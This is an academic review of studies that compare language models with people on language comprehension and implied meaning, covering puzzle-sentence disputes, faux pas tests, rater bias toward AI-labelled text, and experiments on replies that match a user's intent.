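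Neither argument justifies the opposite mistake, which is to take fluent text as proof of humanlike understanding. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, compare it to saying that a painter knows a person because the painter can copy that person's face from photographs. Millière and Rathkopf think this mistake may be the more irresponsible of the two, and they suspect that researchers fall into anthropocentrism because they want to avoid it. But they cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's point that researchers shouldn't fight one bias by entrenching another.

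### Tests that people cannot take

One proposed remedy is to look at models' probabilities instead of asking them questions. A model asked which of two sentences is better English has to make a judgement about language as well as know the grammar. Researchers can avoid that extra demand by checking whether the model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Millière and Rathkopf report that Hu and Frank found this often gives better results than asking.

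Researchers can read the probability a model assigns to a sentence, but they can't do this with a person. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) argues that if models are human-like, they should succeed at tasks that work for humans, and that using a method that suits only models undermines the comparison. A lower probability doesn't show that the model recognises a sentence as wrong, either. In *Reply to Hu et al.*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) make a related argument that applying different standards to people and models leads researchers to overestimate the models.

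For implied meaning, models' probabilities have not proved a better measure of competence than their answers. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) used 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot", to test whether six small, older models took the weaker word to rule out the stronger one. In most cases, the models' probabilities favoured the implied reading less often than their answers did, and the two measures were only weakly related. Cho concludes that neither measure is enough to establish competence on its own.

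Cho also compared having the models judge one interpretation at a time with having them see both and pick one. Nearly all of the models scored higher when they saw both. Several of the Qwen models, shown both, chose the implied interpretation almost regardless of the words. People readily infer "not all" from "some" but are much less inclined to infer "not hot" from "warm". The answer key counted "not hot" as correct every time, so these Qwen models earned very high scores by ignoring a distinction that people make.

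### The dispute over puzzle sentences

The best-known dispute over whether models and people are compared on equal terms began when Dentella and colleagues asked both groups 40 questions about who did what to whom. In one, they stated that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. They asked seven models every question six times. Three times they let the models answer at any length, and three times they told them to use one word. They tested most of the models in December 2023. Each of 400 people answered half of the questions three times.

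The seven models as a group did no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 83% and the next best, Falcon and Llama 2, scored 66%, while people got about 90% right and rarely changed their answers. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language. They expected the complaint that averaging the models was unfair to GPT-4, so they compared it with the best people, 51 of whom had made no mistakes. That comparison is also uneven, because each person had answered only 20 questions in one format while GPT-4 had answered all 40 in both, and among 400 people some were likely to make no mistakes.

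The main reply came from Goldberg and colleagues, including two of the researchers Leivada and colleagues had been answering. They suspected that people had done well by looking back at the statement after reading the question. They gave the puzzles to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together, and for the other half the statement disappeared before the question appeared. Those who could reread the statement scored 85.2%, and those who couldn't scored 73.0%. The lower score is below those Goldberg and colleagues give for one-word answers from Falcon (76%) and GPT-4 (81%). A newer reasoning model from OpenAI's o1 series got everything right.

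Goldberg and colleagues regard the version without rereading as the more natural test of comprehension, and it may well be for speech. But a language model has the whole statement available while it writes its answer, so taking the statement away from people removes one inequality and creates another. For typed messages, which both people and assistants can reread, 85.2% seems the fairer baseline. GPT-4 falls slightly short of people on that baseline, while the result for o1 holds on either one.

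The objection to the answer key is stronger. In 40% of the puzzles, the question asked about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. One puzzle states that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and asks whether Mary was kissed "in this context". The answer in the key is no, because the puzzle doesn't state that anyone kissed her. Many readers would assume that at least one of them kissed her back. Dentella and colleagues acknowledged that some people read such verbs this way, but still scored "yes" as an error. People made more mistakes on these puzzles than on the others, in the original data and in both new groups, as did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. So these items penalised anyone who went beyond the literal words, which a test of implied meaning would reward.

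Goldberg and colleagues also had two coders re-mark the models' longer answers, and the coders judged the original marking ungenerous or wrong for a quarter of them. Some of the new marks are debatable too. One answer they defend says "yes", which may be a reasonable reading, but it gives the poor argument that, because Cleo kissed Alice, Mary "might have witnessed or joined the act".

Finally, they compared the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to the right and wrong answers, and found that it gave the right answer a higher probability for every puzzle. This is evidence of an ability that the model had not shown in its replies, although Leivada and colleagues' complaint about tests that people cannot take fully applies here. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, the journal version of the reply, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) maintain that the apparent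 deficits may reflect the design of the task more than the models.

Members of the original team have since put the puzzles into eleven more languages. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, tested 40 native speakers of each language and three models that were no longer the newest. The table gives their estimates of accuracy for six of the twelve languages:

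| Estimated accuracy (%) | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People scored between 94% and 98% in every language. GPT-4o did not differ reliably from people in Spanish but scored 39 points lower in Japanese, so a researcher who tested only one language could have reached a very different conclusion from one who tested the other. None of the three models did best in English, so the usual practice of testing in English does not show them at their best. The puzzles test literal comprehension, and languages could differ more in what their speakers imply.

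The choice of sentence can also reverse the result. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave people and a large family of models the same comprehension questions on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Overall, the models did better than the people. Their scores were closest to people's on garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", which lead readers to misread the structure at first. The average difference was 17 percentage points on garden-path sentences, compared with 35 on the other kinds.

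### Failing to infer, or declining to say

A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker is unaware of something. Suppose a guest in a story calls a painting hideous, not knowing that the host painted it. To understand what went wrong, a reader has to infer that the guest didn't know, which may not be stated in the story.

Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on tests that included faux pas, irony and indirect requests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at identifying indirect requests but struggled with faux pas, the only test on which LLaMA2 beat people. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that LLaMA2 had a social insight that GPT-4 lacked.

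The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the awkward fact, and the results overturned both conclusions. The GPT models could make the inference but had been extremely conservative about drawing conclusions the story didn't state. LLaMA2's success was illusory and possibly came from a bias toward answering that people don't know things. The speaker in a faux pas never knows the awkward fact, so a model that always answers "she didn't know" gets a perfect score.

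In this case, one set of scores could lead readers to make both of the mistakes that Millière and Rathkopf warn about, and only a further experiment could reveal them. The models are now outdated, but the design is still good. It includes cases in which the usual answer is wrong, and it asks the question in a way that lets a cautious model say what is likely. Caution can still be a fault in an assistant, because a user who hints at something gains nothing if the assistant infers what they mean but won't act on it.

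### Choosing a meaning or stating it

A multiple-choice test lets a model recognise the right meaning instead of producing it, but the wrong options can mislead it. Park and colleagues tested five models on 120 short Korean scenes, 30 for each group of Gricean maxims. In one, Cheol-su is practising the violin and Yeong-hee says, "My dog plays it better." Each model either picked her meaning from four options, one of them literal, or described it in its own words. Three experts marked the descriptions from one to five, and the researchers converted the marks to a 100-point scale.

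| Score out of 100 | All: multiple choice | All: open | Relation: multiple choice | Relation: open | Quality: multiple choice | Quality: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 67.5 | 81.6 | 47.8 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 59.7 | 71.3 | 53.3 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 64.8 |
| LDCC-Solar | 49.4 | 57.0 | 36.7 | 62.5 | 57.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.0 | 60.8 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 |

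Every model scored higher overall with open answers. Some of the improvement may come from the marking, because a half-right description earns some credit and a wrong option earns none. But generous marking should also have raised the scores for Quality, where all five models did slightly or clearly worse.

A better explanation, from Park and colleagues, is that the literal option in the Quality scenes is often absurd, like a dog that plays the violin, so a model can rule it out. In the Relation scenes it is often true, as when there really is pizza in the fridge, whatever else the speaker means by mentioning it. Across the whole test, GPT-3.5 picked the literal option 53.6% of the time, more often than it picked the right one, though its open answers suggest that it understood more than these choices show. LDCC-Solar had more basic trouble with the format, sometimes choosing options that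 didn't exist, such as "5" or "d".

The question format also changed the models' ranking and the gaps between them. LDCC-Solar scored higher than GPT-3.5 on multiple choice but lower on open answers. HyperCLOVA X, a model built for Korean, trailed GPT-4 by almost 14 points on multiple choice and by four on open answers.

Open answers don't always help a model. In the study by Dentella and colleagues, models did worse when they could write at length. Long replies gave them room to contradict themselves. When a model was told to answer in one word, the researchers counted only the first relevant thing it wrote, even if it later said something wrong. The people gave one-word answers under both instructions, so they didn't face the same risk of contradicting themselves.

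A fair comparison using open answers would also need answers written by people and markers who could not tell which ones came from a machine.

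## Do raters hold a model's words to the same standard as a person's?

Raters who don't know the source of a text often score a model's writing above a person's, partly for reasons that have little to do with understanding. They usually give the same text somewhat lower scores, especially for warmth and care, if they believe a model wrote it. These two tendencies sometimes cancel out.

### What earns full marks

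In *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?*, Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2023) had people and models write their own interpretations of 20 short dialogues. In most of the dialogues, a speaker breaks one of Grice's maxims. The only question was "How do you interpret this dialogue?", and each answer was scored from one to five.

GPT-4 averaged 4.80, above the best of the 147 people (4.55). The first 71 participants, mostly Serbian students with advanced English, averaged 2.80. The 76 native speakers from the United States, added in January 2025, averaged 2.34, so Park and colleagues' objection about native speakers does not explain the gap.

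Two of the researchers graded every answer separately, and the third settled disagreements. The second grader had also written the dialogues. They do not report hiding which answers came from models, and GPT-4's style would probably have identified its answers anyway. But they had predicted that people would outperform the models, so it is not obvious that knowing the source would have helped the models.

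The marking scheme is a bigger problem. A three meant that the answer showed a good grasp of the literal meaning but did not address the wider implications or the cause of the communication problem. A five required the answer to identify that problem. Participants did not know this, because the researchers deliberately did not tell them that the study was about implied meaning. The researchers illustrate irony with two men at a bus stop in pouring rain. One calls the weather marvellous, and the other agrees that it couldn't be better. Somebody who writes "They're joking about the rain" has understood the exchange, but an answer that also explains how the joke works would better meet the criteria for a five.

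Two details suggest that the graders rewarded explicit answers. They disagreed about one answer, on a speaker who had called a run-down apartment a luxurious suite, and settled on a five because the answer spelled out the sarcastic contrast. GPT-3, which averaged 3.25, often stated what a remark implied without explaining what had gone wrong in the conversation, while GPT-4 tended to name the cause, such as ambiguous language.

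Effort probably mattered too. Many of the American participants probably wrote very little. If their average of 2.34 reflected only comprehension, the typical participant would have less than a good grasp of the literal meaning of short dialogues in their own language. Bojić and colleagues suggest that this group, which a market research agency recruited online, may have been less motivated than the students, who took part in person at a university. They also point to differences in age and education.

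The researchers did not control the length of answers. A long answer did not guarantee a high score, because graders deducted one or two points for needless speculation, and Bard's often lengthy answers averaged only 3.75. Still, the gap of two points or more between GPT-4 and people reflects differences in both understanding and how much each explained. In a fairer test, researchers would ask directly what the speaker meant, limit the length of answers and use independent graders.

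### Feedback that raters preferred

Zhao and Hawkins avoided some of these problems in their experiment on polite feedback. They told the models to keep replies short so that they would be comparable in length to people's. A separate group of 156 raters then compared the replies, each judging four scenarios. Each scenario stated what the speaker really thought of a performance, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and most also stated the speaker's goal.

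Raters chose the model's reply over the person's in 66% of these comparisons. This share was highest when the speaker wanted to be informative (72%) and lowest when the scenario gave no goal (58%).

Some of this preference does seem to reflect competence. Raters also compared pairs of replies written either both by models or both by people, with one reply written for the stated goal and the other for a different goal. They picked the matching reply 75% of the time when models wrote both and 66% of the time when people did. When the replies differed in the opinion they were meant to express, the figures were 76% and 71%. Models therefore adapted their feedback to the situation at least as clearly as people did.

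But the models also kept hedging when the speaker was pleased with the performance, and raters did not penalise this. As the speaker's opinion improved, people used less distancing politeness, such as hedges, and more of the kind that builds rapport. In one scenario, Karen gives Jenny's poem two hearts out of three and wants to be accurate. A person wrote, "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." A model wrote that Karen liked most of it, "but there's definitely room for improvement in a few places."

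The mix of politeness strategies did not differ reliably between the replies raters chose and those they rejected (p = 0.087). A program trained to identify a reply's source was right 83% of the time, but one trained to identify the reply raters preferred was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain the raters' choices, but they suspect that some raters overlooked the stated opinion and goal and picked whatever sounded nicer.

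A preference for nicer replies can't be the whole explanation. The nicer reply is wrong whenever the speaker disliked the performance, so a rater who always picked it would have matched the speaker's real opinion only about half the time. Raters did much better than that. They may have used niceness to choose between replies when both seemed to fit.

Even an attentive rater could miss that a hedge is misleading, because the rater already knows how many hearts Karen gave the poem and Jenny doesn't. Jenny might take the model's reply to mean that Karen had serious doubts, and Zhao and Hawkins warn that people may hear hedged praise as more negative than the speaker intended. The 66% is good evidence that raters liked the models' wording. To find out whether the wording conveys Karen's opinion, researchers would have to show the reply alone to someone in Jenny's position and ask what Karen thought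 of the poem.

### Models against therapists

People might do better against models if they were experts answering real questions. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from an online forum where licensed therapists reply to the public. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, and the researchers did not tell them that a model might have written some of the answers.

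The public rated the models' answers higher on every measure: clarity, answering the question, encouragement, respect and overall liking. The therapists did too, and they also rated the models' answers more professionally acceptable. The evidence from therapists is weaker because there were few of them and many of the differences would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

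The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's about 98% of the time. The models also used a more positive tone, while therapists wrote more simply and more often in the first person. Since the researchers did not match the answers for length, the ratings can't show how much of the models' lead came from understanding the questions better. The therapists were also writing for a public message board, so their answers are a poor guide to how they talk to their own patients.

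After the ratings, Wang and colleagues asked participants to identify who had written each answer. Participants got both authors right about 45% to 60% of the time, depending on the group and the model, compared with about 16% by guessing. So raters who aren't told the source may still work it out. Doing so seems to have made little difference in this study, because members of the public who could tell the answers apart did not rate them detectably differently from those who couldn't.

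Despite the high ratings, 76% of the public said they would rather seek help from a human therapist, and 9% moderately preferred a model. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend a model for general information about mental health, but 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. These answers are compatible with the ratings, since someone can think a reply is well written and still want help from a person who will remember them the following week and can be held responsible.

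### The same words under different labels

When researchers compare human writing with model writing, both the text and its source differ. To isolate the effect of knowing the source, they keep the text the same and change only the label naming a person or a model as the author.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this with literary style. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. For each style, 556 people chose which of two passages fitted it better. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. People chose GPT-4's passage this often:

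| Labels | GPT-4's passage chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3 |
| Correct | 47.8 |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's | 61.5 |

The text was the same throughout, so the labels account for the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the last two rows. The effect was fairly small (Cohen's h, a standard measure for differences between percentages, was 0.28), but it removed GPT-4's lead.

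The human label also named Queneau, a celebrated author, so some of the effect may come from his reputation. Haverals and Martin found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but they tested only AI judges, not people.

One exercise required writers to avoid the letter "e", a rule readers could check. GPT-4 broke it nine times. People chose GPT-4's passage in 12 of 31 cases when it was correctly labeled and in 6 of 33 when it was labeled as Queneau's. The numbers are too small to show that the false label hurt GPT-4, but there is no sign that it helped. A label may have less influence when readers can test the text.

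Labels also affect how people judge medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde varied the advice's stated author. In the first of two studies, with 1,050 people, readers rated advice with a human label as more empathic and more reliable than advice with an AI label. The differences were 0.27 and 0.28 in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Advice credited to a person working with AI was rated no higher than advice credited to AI alone. The label had no detectable effect on how easy readers found the advice to understand.

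### Feeling heard

The people in these experiments judged texts that were not addressed to anyone in particular. People who receive a personal reply can judge whether they were understood, and they also seem to care about the reply's source.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had participants describe a difficult situation of their own and then rate a reply to it. The researchers varied both who wrote the reply and who the recipient believed had written it. Replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat made people feel more heard than replies from other people did, and Bing Chat was better at detecting their emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they believed that the reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), which reviews the experiment, correctly labelled replies from AI and from people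 were rated equally, because the effect of the AI label cancelled out the advantage of the AI's wording.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, reproduced the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as human. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading them. The pattern held across reply lengths, response delays and models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

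Participants also rated replies labeled as human-written as less empathic and supportive when they believed AI had helped write them. Leaving the source out of an evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will ignore it, especially now that many people expect to find AI writing online.

### How large is the label effect beside the effect of the text?

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, compared the two directly. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, and varied the labels independently of the true source. Raters judged the overall quality of each piece and three aspects of empathy: whether the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state, to have experienced similar emotions or situations, and to be motivated to help. The table gives the averages from the first experiment, with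 641 people:

| Average rating out of five | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Detects emotions | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Shares emotions or experience | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Motivated to help | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

Labeling text as AI-written lowered every average rating slightly, but none of these effects met the researchers' standard for a reliable result. Whether an AI or a person actually wrote the text mattered much more. AI text labeled as AI scored higher than human text labeled as human on every measure except shared emotions or experience.

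Nearly a third of participants in the first experiment could not recall what they had been told about authorship, so Festor and colleagues ran a second experiment with 500 people and put the authorship label on every page. This time the AI label reliably lowered ratings of overall quality, from 3.91 to 3.60 (d = 0.26), and of shared emotions or experience, from 3.41 to 3.08 (d = 0.21). The true source had about twice as large an effect on ratings of overall quality (d = 0.53), in favour of AI.

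The item about detecting emotions is the most relevant to whether raters judge a model's understanding fairly. In the second experiment, AI text had its largest lead on this item (d = 0.68), and the label had no reliable effect on it in either experiment. Onlookers thus seem willing to credit a model with noticing what somebody feels, even when they doubt that it shares the feeling. Recipients may be less willing, since the participants in Yin and colleagues' experiment, who were recipients, felt less heard.

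The advice in these experiments was not typical of AI. Festor and colleagues chose the pieces that earlier readers had found most human, all from a condition in which both GPT-4 and the human writers were told to sound human. An AI label might lower ratings more when the text also sounds machine-written. The raters were also not dealing with a break-up themselves, and people who need support may care more about where it comes from.

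### The rater's opinion of AI

Raters who see the same text and label can still score it differently because their attitudes to AI differ. In both of Festor and colleagues' experiments, people with more positive attitudes to AI gave higher ratings on all four measures. This result combines ratings of human and AI texts, so it may partly mean that people enthusiastic about AI are generous raters in general.

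When a task has right and wrong answers, researchers can tell whether generosity leads to mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week or more earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey.

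People who thought well of AI missed more of the errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that people's views of AI did not depend much on how well the system they were using performed.

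Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes and could not assign them, so something else about the sceptics might explain their accuracy, although the result remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The task did not involve implied meaning, but accuracy still varied with attitude even though the task had clear rules and correct answers. Attitudes could matter more when raters judge whether a reply shows understanding of a hint, because there is often no correct answer to check against. A study that recruits mostly enthusiasts could therefore produce different ratings of the same assistant from one that recruits mostly sceptics, and few studies of implied meaning report what their raters thought of AI.

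### When the label is relevant

Raters are most likely to give unlabelled model text too much credit when they treat its form as evidence of something else. A long, patient reply is some evidence that a human writer cares, because it takes a person time to write, but a model can produce one almost instantly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong describes AI as always available, never tired and always patient. A rater who assumes that the author is human may read these qualities as signs of attention and goodwill. The marking in Bojić and colleagues' study involved a similar mistake, because it treated a full explanation as a sign of understanding and a short answer as a sign of a lack of it.

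Text labelled as AI-written gets too little credit when raters are asked about the text itself. A reply that suggests freeing disk space responds to the request for help in the message about the slow laptop, whoever wrote the reply. How well a passage fits a literary style doesn't depend on its author either. A rater who lowers either score after seeing an AI label is making an error, and the style experiment suggests that some people do this.

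It is harder to say whether people are unfair when they doubt the reliability of AI advice. Most patients cannot check medical advice, so it is sensible for them to consider who gave it. How much they should discount AI advice depends on how accurate it is compared with a doctor's, which an experiment on labels doesn't measure. Readers may also misunderstand the label. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Readers assumed that "AI-generated" meant that no human had been involved, so they penalised a headline that a journalist wrote with some help from AI as if AI had written it alone.

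When raters judge whether somebody cares, it can matter a great deal who wrote the words. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to truly feel or care, and that feeling and caring are what make social support effective. *Empathy as a predictive signal*, a 2026 article by the psychologist Anat Perry, offers a related defence of rating a model's words lower. As the blog post *why your brain doesnt trust robot hugs* (2026) presents the idea, a person's empathy, unlike a model's, is a sign of where you stand in that person's social world. On this view, identical words can deserve different ratings for empathy, because a friend who writes them may also turn up when you need help.

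*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) objects that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient thinks of its source. A parent's empathy is still valuable if the child doubts it, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. This is a good reason not to treat a drop in ratings as proof that the support was worthless, but it does not show that recipients are wrong to want to know whether anyone cares about them.

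On one item, raters may even have given the AI label too little weight. Festor and colleagues' participants rated whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations. GPT-4 has never been through a break-up, yet in the first experiment its advice averaged 3.23 out of five on this item when labelled as AI-written, slightly above the middle of the scale. Any raters who meant their ratings literally were crediting the model with experiences it hasn't had, but some may have been describing the impression the words gave, since they were asked only how the author "seems".

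## Do people rate an assistant higher when it catches what they meant?

People probably do rate an assistant higher when it catches what they meant, but the difference looks modest, and no experiment has yet shown how much of it comes from catching the meaning. An ideal test would show people pairs of replies that differ only in whether the assistant picked up what the user implied. Hota and Jokinen came closest by giving models a description of the intent behind each message. People rated the resulting replies higher than those the same models wrote without the description.

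### Three kinds of request

Hota and Jokinen class a message by what its sender wants in return. Three of their sample messages show the differences:

- Seeking information: a graphic designer's laptop is wearing out, and the designer asks for durable models. A fitting reply would start by naming a suitable laptop and explaining why it is good for design work.
- Seeking direction: a new gardener finds that everything they plant withers, and asks for help starting a vegetable garden in a small backyard. A fitting reply would start with the first thing to do, such as finding a spot that gets at least six hours of sun.
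- Expressing a feeling: someone has watched their community rally behind a local cause and asks whether it isn't inspiring. They don't need any information, so a fitting reply would start by sharing the feeling, perhaps with "It really is, and it's easy to forget how kind people can be."

The designer and the gardener ask directly for what they want, so a model could read them literally and still answer well. A message such as "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is harder because it contains no question. If many of the study's 30 messages were as direct as the designer's, models had few chances to miss an implied meaning, and the results may understate how much people value an assistant that catches one.

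### Telling the model what the user wants

In one condition, the model received only the message. In the other, it also received instructions that told it to be a helpful and context-aware assistant, named the kind of intent behind the message, and described what the reply should do. For example, a reply to a request for direction should provide actionable steps, and a reply to an expression of feeling should acknowledge the user's state and engage with it.

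Hota and Jokinen call the condition without instructions "literal", but nothing in it made the model read the message literally. The model could still infer the intent, and presumably often did with messages as plain as the gardener's. The comparison therefore measures how much a model gains from being given the intent rather than having to infer it, as a real assistant must.

### A gain of about a quarter of a point

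In Experiment 2, 84 people rated replies from GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B for relevance and quality, each on a scale from one to five. Relevance meant how well the reply matched the intent of the message. Quality covered clarity, coherence, grammar and usefulness.

The published estimates imply that relevance averaged 4.21 with the instructions and 3.94 without them, and that quality averaged 3.90 with them and 3.64 without. Both differences are about 0.27 points, as if roughly one rater in four had given one point more. With the margin of error, each difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

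The gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.40 points across the three classes and the different scales. This variation could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that knowing the intent helps more with feelings than with facts.

The same estimates show how the gain compares with the differences between models:

| Difference in average rating (points) | Relevance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
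| With and without the instructions | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Highest-rated and lowest-rated model | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| Highest-rated and fourth-rated model | 0.12 | 0.12 |

One model was rated far lower than the other four. Replacing it with the best model would have raised ratings four to six times as much as adding the instructions did. But among the other four, ratings were so similar that adding the instructions made more difference than the choice of model.

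The instructions may help weak models more, but Hota and Jokinen's experiment doesn't establish this. The first version of their paper reported that smaller models benefited disproportionately, and the lowest-rated model gained the most (0.45 points for relevance and 0.36 for quality). However, their tests found no reliable difference between models in how much the instructions helped (p = 0.28 for relevance and 0.52 for quality).

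### Ten selected pairs

In Experiment 3, 29 people each chose between two replies to ten messages. They preferred the reply written with the instructions 67.6% of the time, but the experiment used only pairs whose earlier ratings had differed by more than two points. Such pairs must be unusual, since the average difference is 0.27 points, so the figure doesn't show how often people would prefer replies written with the instructions in general.

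How much this matters depends on how common the large differences are. If one pair in ten had such a difference and people split evenly on the other nine, the reply written with the instructions would win about 52% of all comparisons (0.1 × 67.6 + 0.9 × 50). If half of all pairs had such a difference, it would win about 59%. The results of Experiment 3 are compatible with either.

Selection can also exaggerate the differences within the chosen pairs. A reply may lead by two points partly because a few generous people happened to rate it and a few harsh ones rated the other. If the earlier ratings favoured the reply with the instructions in all ten pairs, new judges preferred the lower-rated reply about a third of the time, which suggests that luck contributed to the leads.

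Hota and Jokinen calculated that a result as lopsided as theirs would be extremely unlikely if people had no preference (p = 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). That calculation treats the 290 choices as independent, although they came from 29 people judging the same ten pairs. We can learn a fair amount about those ten pairs from the experiment, but very little about others.

Hota and Jokinen drew a stronger conclusion from this in the first version of their paper than in the revision. They first described the preference task without mentioning the selection, and concluded that users actively seek communication that feels sensitive to context. In the revision, they call the pairs a "targeted comparison set" and present the sample replies as illustrations. They also changed their statement that the preferred reply to the graphic designer "is more tailored" to say that it "appears more tailored", and the design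 supports only this more cautious wording.

### What else changed in the replies

The instructions may have improved the replies in ways that had little to do with understanding. With them, the gardener would have received a series of short steps, from checking the sunlight to harvesting. The reply without them wanders from vertical gardens to hydroponics to greenhouses and repeats whole sentences. Most people would prefer the first even if they thought both had understood the question.

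Hota and Jokinen attribute people's choices largely to organisation, clarity and warmth. Their analyses compare conditions, models and classes of message, but don't adjust for length, tone or structure. Length alone can't explain every preference, because people favoured the shorter, more focused reply in the graphic designer's case. But the experiments can't show how much people were responding to a better grasp of the request and how much to better presentation.

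An answer's structure can be part of responding to what someone meant. A person who asks for direction needs steps, so giving the answer in steps helps meet the request. If researchers removed every difference in structure, they would remove some of the effect they were trying to measure.

A better comparison would give the model the same general advice about being helpful in both conditions, but name the right intent in one and a wrong or neutral intent in the other. If ratings rose only with the right intent, the general advice could not be the reason. Researchers could also ask the model for steps without mentioning what the user wants, to see how much of the gain comes from the format.

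The ratings may also differ from those real users would give. The messages had no real senders, so Hota and Jokinen asked people to imagine that they were talking to the model. Someone imagining a dead vegetable patch can judge whether a reply suits the message, but can't try the advice in a garden and has no feelings about the plants.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

One sample reply shows why telling a model the user's intent might help even if it had already inferred it. Without the instructions, a model answered the person who was moved by their community by noting that the user "is expressing their positive feelings". This describes the message correctly but doesn't respond to it.

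Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied this gap directly. In Kwon's test messages, a user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, and only the lead-in differs. In one, the user says they are proud of the birdhouse and don't usually share such things, while in the other they ask the model to be blunt about the birdhouse's flaws.

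Kwon trained a simple classifier to predict the user's intent from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, just before it replied. The classifier was right every time, even for lead-ins whose wording was not in its training data. A classifier that used only the words of the message did no better than guessing. Yet when users wanted recognition, only 65% of the model's replies fit that intent, and the rest offered unrequested feedback.

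The information was also present when users only hinted at what they wanted, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The classifier identified the intent in 87% to 95% of these cases across six models, although the intent was also easier to identify from the words alone (65%). The classifier's success shows that the relevant distinction is available inside the model before it replies, but it doesn't prove that the model understands the user.

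When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B what the user intended, the share of fitting replies rose from 65% to 93%. Telling the model only to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the share to 45%, perhaps because this prompted the model to offer help. An instruction to pay attention to what users want can therefore make replies less fitting if it doesn't specify what that is.

Kwon also changed the replies by altering the model's internal activity. This raised the share of fitting replies to 98%, but it also suppressed most of the criticism that other users had explicitly requested.

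These results suggest that the instructions in Hota and Jokinen's experiments may have produced the gain by prompting models to act on what they had already worked out, rather than by teaching them something they had missed. But some models failed much less often than others. Three of Kwon's six models respected a wish for recognition 57% to 65% of the time, and the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. All six were small or medium-sized models from 2024 or earlier, so the strongest assistants of 2026 may rarely have this problem.

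Three people, including Kwon, marked a sample of replies only for whether they contained unrequested feedback. Kwon did not ask whether people liked the fitting replies better. Kwon also says that respecting the wish for recognition isn't always right, since a kind reader might still offer a gentle suggestion.

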